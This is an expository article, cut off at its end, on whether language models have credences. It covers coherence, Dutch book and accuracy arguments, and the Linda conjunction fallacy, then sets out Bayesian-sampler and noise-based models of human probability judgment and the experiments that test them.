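# Sampling-Based Accounts of Belief and the Attribution of Credences to AI

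## What a credence is, and why inconsistent answers seem to rule one out

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give inconsistent answers when asked how likely things are, and some researchers take this as a sign that they have no credences at all. People's answers are inconsistent too, so the dispute about language models draws heavily on the psychology of human judgment. Some cognitive scientists defend sampling accounts, on which people estimate probabilities by calling a few cases to mind. On these accounts, a person's answers can be inconsistent even when their underlying probabilities are consistent.

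### Credences and coherence

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), someone who says "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" expresses a credence of 0.7. "I think I switched off the gas" expresses an outright belief, which a person either has or lacks. Philosophers disagree about what a credence is, but Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* sets out a core that most uses of the notion share. A credence measures how plausible something looks to the agent, and it responds to evidence. It also combines with what the agent wants to guide action, so of two people with a credence of 0.7 about the gas, one may go back to the house while the other, who has less to lose, walks on.

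A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Every credence lies between 0 and 1, a logical truth gets 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So if someone with coherent credences is 0.7 confident that the gas is off, they are 0.3 confident that it is on. Nor can they be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is coherent but almost certainly wrong.

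The best-known argument for coherence concerns bets and goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a person is 0.70 confident that the gas is off and 0.40 confident that it is on, and will buy or sell bets at matching prices. A ticket that pays $1 if the gas is off then costs 70 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it is on costs 40 cents. A bookmaker sells the person both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the person loses 10 cents whether the gas is on or off. If the credences were 0.70 and 0.20, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the person for 90 cents and collect $1, and the person would again lose 10 cents.

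A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one, and that a converse theorem from 1955 shows that coherent prices, which follow those rules, are safe, at least for a finite number of bets. It is less clear how much this proves, because a person can decline to bet, and prices that guarantee a loss on one set of bets guarantee a gain if the bets are reversed. Ramsey and de Finetti regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, which would be a fault even in someone who never bets.

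The accuracy argument does not rely on bets. It measures the error of a credence as its squared distance from the truth value (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a smaller total error whatever the facts turn out to be. No coherent set can be improved on in this way. For instance, moving from credences of 0.70 that the gas is off and 0.40 that it is on to 0.65 and 0.35 lowers the total error from 0.250 to 0.245 if the gas is off, and from 0.850 to 0.845 if it is on.

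### The Linda experiment

People often fall short of this standard, and the most famous demonstration involves the conjunction rule. Under this rule, "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had majored in philosophy, and as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants in the main study ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

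Across the Linda problem and a parallel one about an accountant named Bill, 88% of participants ranked the conjunction above the less likely of its two parts. Training in statistics hardly mattered. On the Linda problem, 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked the options this way, as did 85% of doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

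Tversky and Kahneman then made the relation between the two statements harder and harder to miss.

| Version of the Linda problem | Participants | Share committing the conjunction fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with the first reworded "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
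| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

The rating version tested whether participants had read the question differently. Given only two options, a participant might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", and on that reading choosing "feminist bank teller" breaks no rule. Someone who rates each statement separately has less reason to read it that way, yet the result barely changed. Asking people to bet reduced the error more, perhaps because it made them picture the case in which one bet pays and the other does not. Most participants did not defend their answers when the experimenters raised the matter afterwards. One agreed that the rule was valid and added, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Tversky and Kahneman's explanation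 was that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The pieces, or tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. If token *k* has score $x_k$, its probability is

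$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer picks. Take a vocabulary of just two tokens with scores 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first token has a probability of 0.73. At 0.5 this rises to 0.88, and at 2 it falls to 0.62. Low temperatures thus favour the front-runner, and high ones give outsiders a chance.

The program generates text by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over possible tokens. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw might yield "David". The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again, and the next draw might yield "Fincher". Because the draws are random, the same model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

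Researchers usually measure a model's confidence in one of three ways. Take the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The simplest way is to ask the model how confident it is and record 0.75 if it replies "75%". The second is to ask it 100 times who directed the film and count the answers. Ninety-five answers of "David Fincher" suggest a confidence of about 0.95, whereas 40 for Fincher, 35 for Sofia Coppola and 25 for Quentin Tarantino suggest about 0.40. The third is to enter "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and use the probability of the token "True" in the next-token distribution as the confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collected 27 methods of estimating confidence, which fall into these same three families.

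The readings need not agree, and Keeling and Street have doubts about each. A stated number is itself randomly sampled. The frequencies depend on the temperature, which someone outside the model chose. And a token probability attaches to a piece of text, while a credence attaches to a proposition. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the token reading also depends heavily on what comes before the answer. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed while changing the text before it. The answer's token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had originally produced it. It is also unclear what a stated number reflects inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers whether the number is simply a readout of token probabilities or comes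 from a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

### Two kinds of inconsistency

A report, as used here, is the answer that a person or a language model gives on one occasion. A model's reports can be inconsistent in that it may answer 70% now and 80% when asked the same question again. Random sampling makes some of this variation inevitable at ordinary temperatures, and changes in the question's wording add more.

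Reports can also be inconsistent when the answers to linked questions break the rules of probability. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about a stock's next-day return, putting each question in a separate session. In one especially bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between zero and one standard deviation below it, and 0.3833 that it would fall between zero and one standard deviation above it. The model gave 0.8167 for the whole range, although the two parts add up to 0.7833.

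That is enough for a Dutch book. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each half of the band and sells a third of a ticket on the whole. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a little over one cent for each dollar of total stake. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of forecasts. In this case, moving each of the three numbers by about 0.011 makes them coherent, and no smaller shift does.

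Either kind of inconsistency can occur without the other. A model at a temperature near zero might give a probability of 0.70 that the gas is off and 0.40 that it is on, and repeat those incoherent answers every time. Another model's answers might scatter by several points around averages of 0.70 and 0.30. Those averages are coherent, but its two answers on any one occasion will almost never sum to 1. A researcher who asks each linked question only once cannot distinguish these models. The researcher would need to repeat the questions and check for persistent incoherence, which remains after averaging over repeats and wordings.

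### The argument from inconsistency

The case against credences in language models then runs as follows.

1. Having credences requires approximate coherence.
2. Language models' answers are not approximately coherent.
3. So language models have no credences.

"Approximate" is there because nobody's answers are perfectly coherent, and rounding alone can spoil a sum.

Premise 1 goes further than the Dutch book and accuracy arguments. Those arguments aim to show that credences ought to be coherent, so someone could still have incoherent credences and be at fault for it. According to premise 1, a system that is incoherent enough has no credences at all. Some philosophical theories of belief support this premise. On one of them, a system has beliefs only if the hypothesis that it is a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein list coherence as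 a condition for attributing belief, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) takes up their proposal. By contrast, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes coherence among stated probabilities from a good fit between those probabilities and decisions, and allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

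Evidence about people also bears on premise 1, since most of us, though not everyone, take people to have credences. Icard recounts how experiments like the Linda study led many to doubt that the mind represents probabilities at all. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished the "psychological" probabilities that show in a person's behaviour, which he did not expect to obey the rules of probability, from the "subjective" probabilities that the person reaches after working to make them consistent. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic piece by the blogger Jessica, a heckler complains that a language model's numbers "may not act like real probabilities", and the speaker replies that people's numbers often break the axioms too.

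Premise 2 can be tested by experiment, most directly with linked questions. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) checked models' answers against probability identities, which are sums that must equal zero if the judgments are coherent, and found that the sums were often not zero. Across the 15 newer models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the average guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from about 0.2 cents to about 20 cents per dollar staked. Repeating questions also helps test the premise, because it separates scatter from persistent incoherence. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that some persistent incoherence remains in seven frontier models, concentrated on particular items.

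However, premise 1 is about credences and premise 2 is about answers, so the conclusion follows only if a model's answers reflect its credences fairly accurately. Andrews and Sarkar note that coherence, as they measure it, is a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to anything a model believes. Formal sampling accounts describe a process that starts from coherent probabilities and produces incoherent reports, and experiments on people test whether human judgment works that way. Other researchers look for credences in models' choices and internal states instead of in a single answer. For example, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different requests about the same case, some for probabilities and some for decisions. They found that for the most capable models, one inferred number predicted most of the replies well.

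## Formal models: how a few mental samples and a prior produce incoherent judgments

On a sampling account, a person judging how likely Linda is to be a bank teller calls to mind a few women who fit her description, some remembered and some imagined, and notices how many of them are bank tellers. Each woman who comes to mind is one mental sample, and the number the person then gives is a report. The difference matters because researchers also use "sampling" to mean asking the same question repeatedly. Someone who thinks of ten women and answers "20%" has drawn ten mental samples and given one report. If an experimenter asks three times, and the person calls ten women to mind afresh each time, that makes thirty mental samples and three reports.

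The cases that come to mind depend on an underlying probability, θ, which is the chance that the next woman the person thinks of is a bank teller. It is also the share of bank tellers there would be if the person could keep thinking of women forever. The person need not store θ anywhere and cannot find it by introspection. It may also be wrong, since coherent probabilities need not be accurate.

Sampling accounts assume that the underlying probabilities, θ, are coherent. This assumption is natural if the cases all come from a single process, because every feminist bank teller who comes to mind is also a bank teller. Suppose someone's underlying probabilities for Linda are 0.10 that she is a bank teller, 0.80 that she is a feminist and 0.08 that she is both.

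### Counting cases

The simplest way to turn cases into a judgment is to report a relative frequency. If *S* of the *N* women who come to mind are bank tellers, the report is *S*/*N*. Someone who answers every question about Linda from the same ten women will give coherent answers, because the feminist bank tellers and the other bank tellers among them add up to all the bank tellers.

However, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, think it unrealistic to assume that people recall or imagine the same cases for each question. If the cases are new each time, relative frequencies are coherent only on average. Over many reports, *S*/*N* has mean θ and variance θ(1−θ)/*N*, so the answers to any one round of linked questions will rarely satisfy the rules of probability.

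Small samples also give extreme answers. A person who thinks of only one woman must estimate the probability as 0 or 1. If θ is 0.10 and the person thinks of ten women, there is still a 35% chance that none of them is a bank teller, and the person would then judge it impossible that Linda is one. Someone who had lost every lottery they entered would likewise conclude that they could never win. Thinking of more cases helps, but slowly. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be sure, at odds of 1,000 to 1, of coming within 0.02 of the right value.

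### Adding a prior

In Zhu and colleagues' Bayesian sampler, people combine the count with a prior, which is a view about how probable things tend to be in general. Zhu and colleagues represent the prior by a symmetric Beta distribution, Beta(β, β), whose density at a probability *p* is proportional to $p^{\beta-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. When β is 1, all probabilities are equally plausible beforehand. When β is below 1, values near 0 and 1 are more plausible than values near 0.5, and when β is above 1, the reverse holds. A person uses the same generic prior for every question.

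Bayes' rule says how to combine this prior with the cases. Finding *S* bank tellers among *N* women multiplies the density by $p^{S}(1-p)^{N-S}$. The result is another Beta distribution, Beta(β+*S*, β+*N*−*S*), and the person reports its mean:

$$R = \frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

In effect, the person adds β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses to the real count. With β at 1, someone who has thought of only one woman, who is a bank teller, reports a probability of 2/3 instead of 1. As β approaches 0, the report approaches the relative frequency of hits in the sample.

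The number of hits varies from one occasion to the next. If the cases are independent, *S* has a binomial distribution with mean *N*θ and variance *N*θ(1−θ). Putting these into the formula for the report gives

$$E[R] = \frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[R] = \frac{N\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2\beta)^2}$$

The mean report is a weighted average of θ and 0.5, so the prior pulls reports toward 0.5, an effect psychologists call conservatism. With ten cases and β at 1, an underlying probability of 0.10 gives a mean report of 0.167, and one of 0.80 gives 0.75. Even a prior that favours extreme values has this effect, because it still adds a positive amount to the counts both for and against the event.

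The prior's pull remains even when many reports are averaged. If each report rests on ten mental samples, a thousand reports will average about 0.167 rather than the underlying probability of 0.10. Using more samples for each report reduces the error, and with a hundred the mean report falls to 0.108. A researcher who knew *N* and β could also work backwards from the average to θ, but the average itself equals θ only if the prior has no weight.

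Using a prior to distort its estimates can make a mind more accurate, where accuracy means closeness to θ, not to the facts about the world. If underlying probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 1, the average squared error is 1/(6*N*) for relative frequency and 1/(6(*N*+2)) for the Bayesian sampler. The prior reduces the error from 0.167 to 0.056 with one sample, but only from 0.017 to 0.014 with ten.

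These figures assume that the prior matches the real spread of probabilities. Zhu and colleagues also simulated mismatched priors, and found that with one to four cases the prior still improved accuracy if it was fairly close to the truth. The gain is also an average over many events. For an event with a θ of 0.01 and four cases, a β of 1 makes the squared error about eleven times larger than plain counting does. A prior with a smaller β would do less harm, and there is some reason to expect one. Zhu and colleagues fitted a prior to how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" occur in British English and the numbers people attach to them, and the best fit was Beta(0.27, 0.27).

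The prior makes judgments more accurate but also makes them incoherent. Suppose a person thinks of one woman, a feminist bank teller, and uses her to answer every question. With β at 1, they report 2/3 for "bank teller", 2/3 for "feminist bank teller" and 1/3 for "bank teller but not a feminist". The last two should sum to the first, but they sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues reply that someone who draws fresh cases for each question could not be coherent anyway. That is true of any single round of answers, but the random variation from fresh cases averages out over many rounds, while the effect of the prior does not. The Bayesian sampler's answers therefore remain incoherent on average, unlike those of a person who simply counted.

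A person can use a prior and still avoid persistent incoherence. The women who come to mind are of four kinds, depending on whether each is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist. The person could add β imaginary women of each kind, which adds 2β bank tellers but only β feminist bank tellers. Zhu and colleagues show that this prior, called a Dirichlet prior, yields reports that are coherent on average if every question gets the same number of cases. The persistent incoherence comes from using the same generic prior for simple and compound questions.

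Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such priors contradict each other. A person cannot consistently regard all probabilities as equally plausible for "feminist bank teller", "bank teller but not a feminist" and "bank teller". They suggest that people may do it anyway because it is often unclear whether a question is simple or compound. For example, knocking down a coconut at a fair might or might not include leaving it intact. So on this account θ is coherent, but the priors that help produce the report are not.

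### Which sums come out right

If *d* = β/(*N*+2β), the mean report is (1−2*d*)θ + *d*. The incoherence follows a pattern because each underlying probability is multiplied by the same factor, 1−2*d*, and then increased by the same constant, *d*. Each report in a sum therefore contributes one *d*. With ten cases and β = 1, *d* is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The underlying probabilities that Linda is a bank teller and that she is not sum to 1, so the mean reports sum to (1−2*d*) + 2*d*, which is also 1. The two reports shift by equal amounts in opposite directions. This depends on the prior being symmetric, since a prior that favored high probabilities would push the sum above 1.

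The same reasoning applies to probability identities, the sums that should equal zero. One example is

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

The underlying probabilities cancel because they are coherent. The two positive terms add 2*d* and the two negative terms subtract it, so the average is zero. For Linda, the four mean reports are 0.167, 0.750, 0.150 and 0.767. They cancel exactly, even though each differs from the underlying probability.

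The constants do not cancel in

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

This identity has two positive terms and one negative term, so its average is *d*, or β/(*N*+2β). If every report rests on the same number of cases, the average for such identities is the number of positive terms minus the number of negative terms, multiplied by *d*. The same arithmetic explains why people's judgments of the parts of an event often add up to more than their judgment of the whole. If a person judges the chance of dying from each of four separate causes, and then the chance of dying from any of the four, the separate reports add up to 3*d* more than the single one on average, or 0.25 more in the running example.

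Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, introduced this way of testing people's judgments. They argue that cancellation is hard to explain if people rely on rules of thumb that ignore probability theory, since the errors in four separate judgments would have to match. But someone who answers 0.5 to every question also passes the test, averaging zero on the identity with four terms and 0.5 on the one with three. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* identifies this as the limiting case of the Bayesian sampler, in which *N* is 0 and the judgment depends only on the prior. The pattern across identities is therefore evidence of coherent underlying probabilities only if the reports also differ between likely and unlikely events.

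### A conjunction fallacy from coherent probabilities

With ten cases per question, the mean report is 0.150 for "feminist bank teller" and 0.167 for "bank teller". The prior narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it, so the averages obey the conjunction rule.

On a single occasion, however, a person who thinks of ten women for one question and a fresh ten for the other may by chance think of more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. With the probabilities assumed here, this happens 28% of the time. The two reports tie 33% of the time and come out in the right order 39% of the time. If the person used the same ten women for both questions, they could never commit the fallacy. Here the fallacy arises only because the samples are separate, and it would occur without any prior.

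But chance cannot explain a fallacy that remains after averaging, so Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer mental samples for questions containing "and" or "or". Checking whether a woman is both a bank teller and a feminist takes two steps instead of one, so a person can check fewer women in the same time. If they draw four samples (*N*′ = 4) instead of ten, the mean report for "feminist bank teller" is (4 × 0.08 + 1)/6, or 0.22, which exceeds the 0.167 for "bank teller".

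| Statement about Linda | Underlying probability | Mean report, ten cases for every question | Mean report, four cases for "and" and "or" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Feminist | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Bank teller and feminist | 0.08 | 0.150 | 0.220 |
| Feminist and not a bank teller | 0.72 | 0.683 | 0.647 |
| Bank teller or feminist | 0.82 | 0.767 | 0.713 |

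The prior has more influence with fewer cases, and it raises the conjunction's small probability above that of its less likely part. The chance of a fallacy on a single occasion rises from 28% to 52%. The last column also contains a disjunction fallacy, because "bank teller or feminist" now has a lower mean report than "feminist" alone.

Using fewer cases for compound questions also changes the averages of the identities. The four-term identity now averages −0.017 instead of zero, and the three-term identity averages 0.100 instead of 0.083. The four-term identity still averages zero when the underlying probabilities of *A* and *B* sum to 1, so small departures from zero in either direction are compatible with the account.

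The assumption has some support, because it also explains why people's estimates of conjunctions and disjunctions vary more than their estimates of simple events. But the account doesn't specify how many cases people sample for a compound question. Researchers choose the number that best fits the data, so the account can accommodate an average conjunction fallacy more than it requires one.

The account allows the mean report for a conjunction to exceed that for one of its parts only when the conjunction's probability is low, because drawing fewer cases moves reports closer to 0.5. With underlying probabilities of 0.70 for *A* and 0.65 for "*A* and *B*", the mean reports are 0.667 and 0.600, so the conjunction rule holds. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, raise this limitation as an objection to the rival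 account of Costello and Watts, and the same arithmetic applies here.

They also object that it is wasteful to discard the cases used for *A* and find new ones for "*A* and *B*". The objection is strongest when a person chooses between two statements side by side, as in one version of the Linda problem, because reusing cases would be easiest then and should make the fallacy disappear. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people retain only a summary of the cases they have thought of, such as a count. That would explain why reuse is difficult, but not why the fallacy is more common in choices than in estimates. To explain this difference, they conjecture that people draw more cases when they have to give a number.

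### The rival account: misread cases

Costello and Watts reach most of the same results without a prior. In their model, called probability theory plus noise, a person's memory holds many episodes, each marked to show whether the event occurred. The person counts the marks and reports a relative frequency, but misreads each mark with a small probability *d*. For example, the person may count a bank teller as something else, or something else as a bank teller.

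The chance that an episode reads as a bank teller is therefore the chance that it is one and the person reads it correctly, plus the chance that it is not and the person misreads it:

$$(1-d)\theta + d(1-\theta) = (1-2d)\theta + d$$

This is the mean report of the Bayesian sampler again, with *d* now standing for an error rate. The accounts have identical averages whenever

$$d=\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

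which Zhu and colleagues call the bridge condition. A person who thinks of ten women and adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss will, on average, give the same answers as a person who adds nothing but misreads one woman in twelve. All the results above about sums and identities carry over.

In the original version of the account, the error rate was the same for every question. This meant that people would judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts at most half the time, well below the 85% rate in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts attributed the higher rates to features of the task, noting that experiments designed to remove those features usually find rates of 50% or less. In later work they let the error rate rise for compound questions, from *d* to *d*+Δ*d*. This has the same effect on average judgments as drawing fewer cases, and a second bridge condition, *d*+Δ*d*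 = β/(*N*′+2β), relates the higher error rate to the smaller sample size *N*′.

The bias is a sensible correction for having few cases in the Bayesian sampler, but an error in reading memory in the rival account. This difference is smaller than it seems, because noise that pulls estimates toward 0.5 can improve accuracy in the same way a prior does. Zhu and colleagues speculate that natural selection may have left such noise in place for that reason.

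#### Conditional probabilities

The averages do differ when a question is conditional. For example, a person might be asked how likely ice is if there is frost, in a place where 10% of days are frosty, 10% are icy, and 80% of frosty days are icy. In the Bayesian sampler, the person calls only frosty days to mind and treats the question like any other. With *d* at 1/12, the mean report is 0.75.

On probability theory plus noise, the person starts from all days, picks out those that read as frosty, and works out what share of these also read as icy. The person may misread the frost and the ice independently. Because frost is rare, about 45% of the days that read as frosty had no frost at all, and most of those had no ice either. The expected share is

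$$\frac{(1-2d)^2P(A\text{ and }B)+d(1-2d)[P(A)+P(B)]+d^2}{(1-2d)P(B)+d}$$

which comes to 0.46 when *A* is ice and *B* is frost.

Oddly, the noisier procedure preserves more of probability theory. Take the identity

$$P(A\text{ if }B)\,P(B)+P(A\text{ if not }B)\,P(\text{not }B)-P(A)$$

On probability theory plus noise it averages zero, because the misread days still form a single set of records that divides neatly into days that read as frosty and days that do not. On the Bayesian sampler the average is

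$$d(1-2d)\,[P(A\text{ if }B)+P(A\text{ if not }B)-2P(A)]$$

This is about 0.04 in the example. It would be negative for two common events that usually go together, and zero for independent events. An experimenter can tell the accounts apart by choosing strongly related events, as Zhu and colleagues did in one of their two experiments. The two predictions are too close to distinguish when the events are weakly related.

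The test does not cleanly separate priors from noise, though, because someone who misreads memories could also search only frosty days from the start. Zhu and colleagues point out that probability theory plus noise, modified in this way, would make the same average predictions as their own account for every kind of question about a pair of events.

#### Mean and variance

A better way to separate a prior from misreading is to look at how much reports scatter when a person answers the same question repeatedly. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, derived what each account implies. Write *M* for the mean report. On the Bayesian sampler θ equals (*M*−*d*)/(1−2*d*), and substituting this into the variance gives

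$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \frac{M(1-M)}{N} - \frac{d(1-d)}{N}$$

The variance forms an inverted U when plotted against the mean. It is highest for events with a mean report of 0.5 and falls to zero at *d* and 1−*d*, rather than at 0 and 1.

Probability theory plus noise gives a similar variance curve, without the subtracted term, in versions where a person draws *N* episodes from memory. That curve reaches zero only at 0 and 1. In the original version, the person counts every episode in memory, so misreading episodes is the only source of variance, and the variance is the same for all events.

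An event that never occurs shows where the subtracted term comes from. With ten cases and β at 1, a Bayesian sampler finds no hits and reports 1/12 every time. Someone who uses no prior and misreads one case in twelve also averages 1/12, but reports zero 42% of the time and a higher number otherwise. Misreading adds scatter because it is random, while a prior adjusts every report by a fixed rule.

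The relation makes repeated reports unusually informative. Averages can be used to estimate only *d*, and many combinations of *N* and β give the same *d*. For example, ten cases with a β of 1 give the same averages as five cases with a β of 0.5, but the variances are twice as large with five cases. If a researcher plots the variance of each question's reports against *M*(1−*M*), the slope of the line is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of mental samples behind each report. The intercept then gives the strength of the prior. It is negative under the Bayesian sampler and zero under probability theory plus noise.

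Ordinary slips such as typing errors add variance, so they tend to hide a negative intercept rather than create one. A negative intercept is therefore fairly strong evidence that people make a correction after sampling the cases. It is not conclusive, because Sundh and colleagues found that some models without mental samples can produce the same pattern at particular parameter settings. In those models, people represent probabilities noisily on a log-odds scale.

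### Cases that depend on one another, and probabilities that do not add up

All these derivations assume that mental samples are independent draws, which is convenient but probably wrong. People who list animals tend to name similar ones in a row, and one imagined bank teller may well prompt another. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) extend the account to samples that depend on earlier ones, and apply it to choices, confidence and response times as well as probability judgments.

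Dependence between samples matters most when the wording of a question determines where the search begins. "Death from heart attack, cancer or other natural causes" covers the same deaths as "death from natural causes", but it starts the search among common causes, so someone who stops after a few cases will find too many hits. The average count then no longer reflects θ, and correcting for the prior will not recover it.

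The Quantum Sequential Sampler of Huang and colleagues departs further from the sampling accounts. It represents a person's state of mind as a vector, an arrow in an abstract space, and each possible answer as a line or plane in that space. The person projects the arrow onto the plane for "bank teller" to judge the probability that Linda is one, and a longer projection means a higher probability. For "feminist bank teller", the person projects the arrow onto "feminist" first and then projects the result onto "bank teller". This can leave a longer arrow than projecting straight onto "bank teller", which makes the conjunction seem more probable than "bank teller" alone. The person then gathers evidence step by step until they settle on a report, without fixing the number of steps in advance.

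The proposal uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe the rules of judgment and does not require quantum physics in the brain. It reduces to ordinary probability for questions that a person can consider together. For other questions, the order of asking affects the answers, and the probabilities behind the reports already contain the conjunction fallacy. Huang and colleagues therefore reject the assumption, shared by both sampling accounts, that a single coherent set of probabilities underlies all of a person's answers.

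## Experiments on people: what supports the sampling accounts and what does not

According to sampling accounts, people's answers vary because each answer rests on a few fresh mental samples, and the probabilities behind those samples are coherent. Experiments support this explanation of the variation fairly well. They are weaker evidence for coherence, because researchers usually assume coherence when they fit a sampling account to people's answers.

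### Two guesses from one person

In 2008 the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess for each question. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger in another group that made the second guess three weeks later. Steegen and colleagues ran a preregistered replication and concluded that the average is more accurate than either guess alone, a conclusion repeated in a McGraw Hill teaching exercise.

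We would expect this "crowd within" effect if each guess contained some random error. Averaging two guesses with independent errors halves the variance of the error, and a delay between guesses makes the errors more independent, probably because people forget their first guess. On a sampling account, the average of two guesses based on ten fresh cases each is as accurate as one guess based on twenty. But random error from any other source would average out in the same way, so the result does not show that people draw mental samples. Averaging also does not remove an error that a person makes every time. In guessing competitions run by a Dutch casino chain, the average of many guesses from one person was barely more accurate than the average of two guesses from different people.

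People's choices also vary from trial to trial. Suppose one of two buttons is correct on 70% of trials. Someone who always presses it will be right 70% of the time, but many people press it on only about 70% of trials, which makes them right 58% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching. Zhu and colleagues describe a sampling explanation, in which people draw a few mental samples on each trial and choose the answer that comes up most often. A person who draws one sample will press the better button 70% of the time. With three samples the figure rises to 78%, and with eleven to 92%.

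People also press the better button more often when correct answers earn more. Sampling accounts explain this as people drawing more samples when more is at stake. But the experiments measured choices, and the number of samples is inferred from them. People might instead pay closer attention when there is money to win. Vul and colleagues (2014) argue that very few samples are enough when each one takes time or effort. In the button task, the first sample raises accuracy from 50% to 58%, while the next two together raise it only to 61%.

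### Judging the weather

Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments to compare the Bayesian sampler with probability theory plus noise. In one, 59 students answered questions about the weather on a random day in England by typing percentages. There were 20 questions for each pair of weather types, including how likely each type is, how likely both are together, and how likely one is if the other occurs. Each student was given two pairs and answered all 40 questions three times, once in each of three separate blocks.

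The pairs were "icy" and "frosty", which are both rare in England, and "normal" and "typical", which are both common. The events in each pair usually occur together. Zhu and colleagues chose them because the two accounts make different average predictions only for "if" questions about related events. For four probability identities, the Bayesian sampler predicts a positive average for the rare pair and a negative one for the common pair, while probability theory plus noise predicts zero for both. Seven of the eight averages differed reliably from zero, all in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts.

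The researchers also fitted each account to each student's average answers by adjusting the underlying probabilities and other settings. The Bayesian sampler fitted best for 40 of the 59 students, probability theory plus noise for 18, and plain relative frequency for one.

A drawback of using near-synonyms is that someone asked about weather that is "normal or typical" may take "typical" as a restatement of "normal" rather than an alternative. When the researchers repeated the fits without any "or" questions, the Bayesian sampler still led, by 37 students to 20. This misreading also cannot explain the results for the four identities, which contain no "or" questions.

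The other experiment, with 84 students, paired "cold" with "rainy" and "windy" with "cloudy", which are less closely related. The identities came out close to zero, which both accounts can accommodate for such events, but the Bayesian sampler again fitted more students' averages (52, against 32 for the other account). These students also judged "warm" and "snowy", a pair that Zhu and colleagues left out of their analysis. Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, notes that many answers about this pair were exactly 0 or 1, perhaps because people reasoned that warm weather rules out snow. Neither account covers that kind of reasoning.

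The results were less clear when Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers instead of averages. With at most 17 mental samples per answer, the Bayesian sampler fit better in both experiments. When the researchers allowed many more samples, the two accounts fit equally well for the closely related pairs, and probability theory plus noise fit better for the others.

Rounding may explain this. A person who always rounds to 70% gives the same answer every time. The Bayesian sampler can produce such steady answers only by drawing many samples, and the prior then has almost no effect. The probability theory plus noise model can produce answers that are both steady and biased, because the bias from misreading samples does not shrink as the number of samples grows.

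### The scatter of repeated answers

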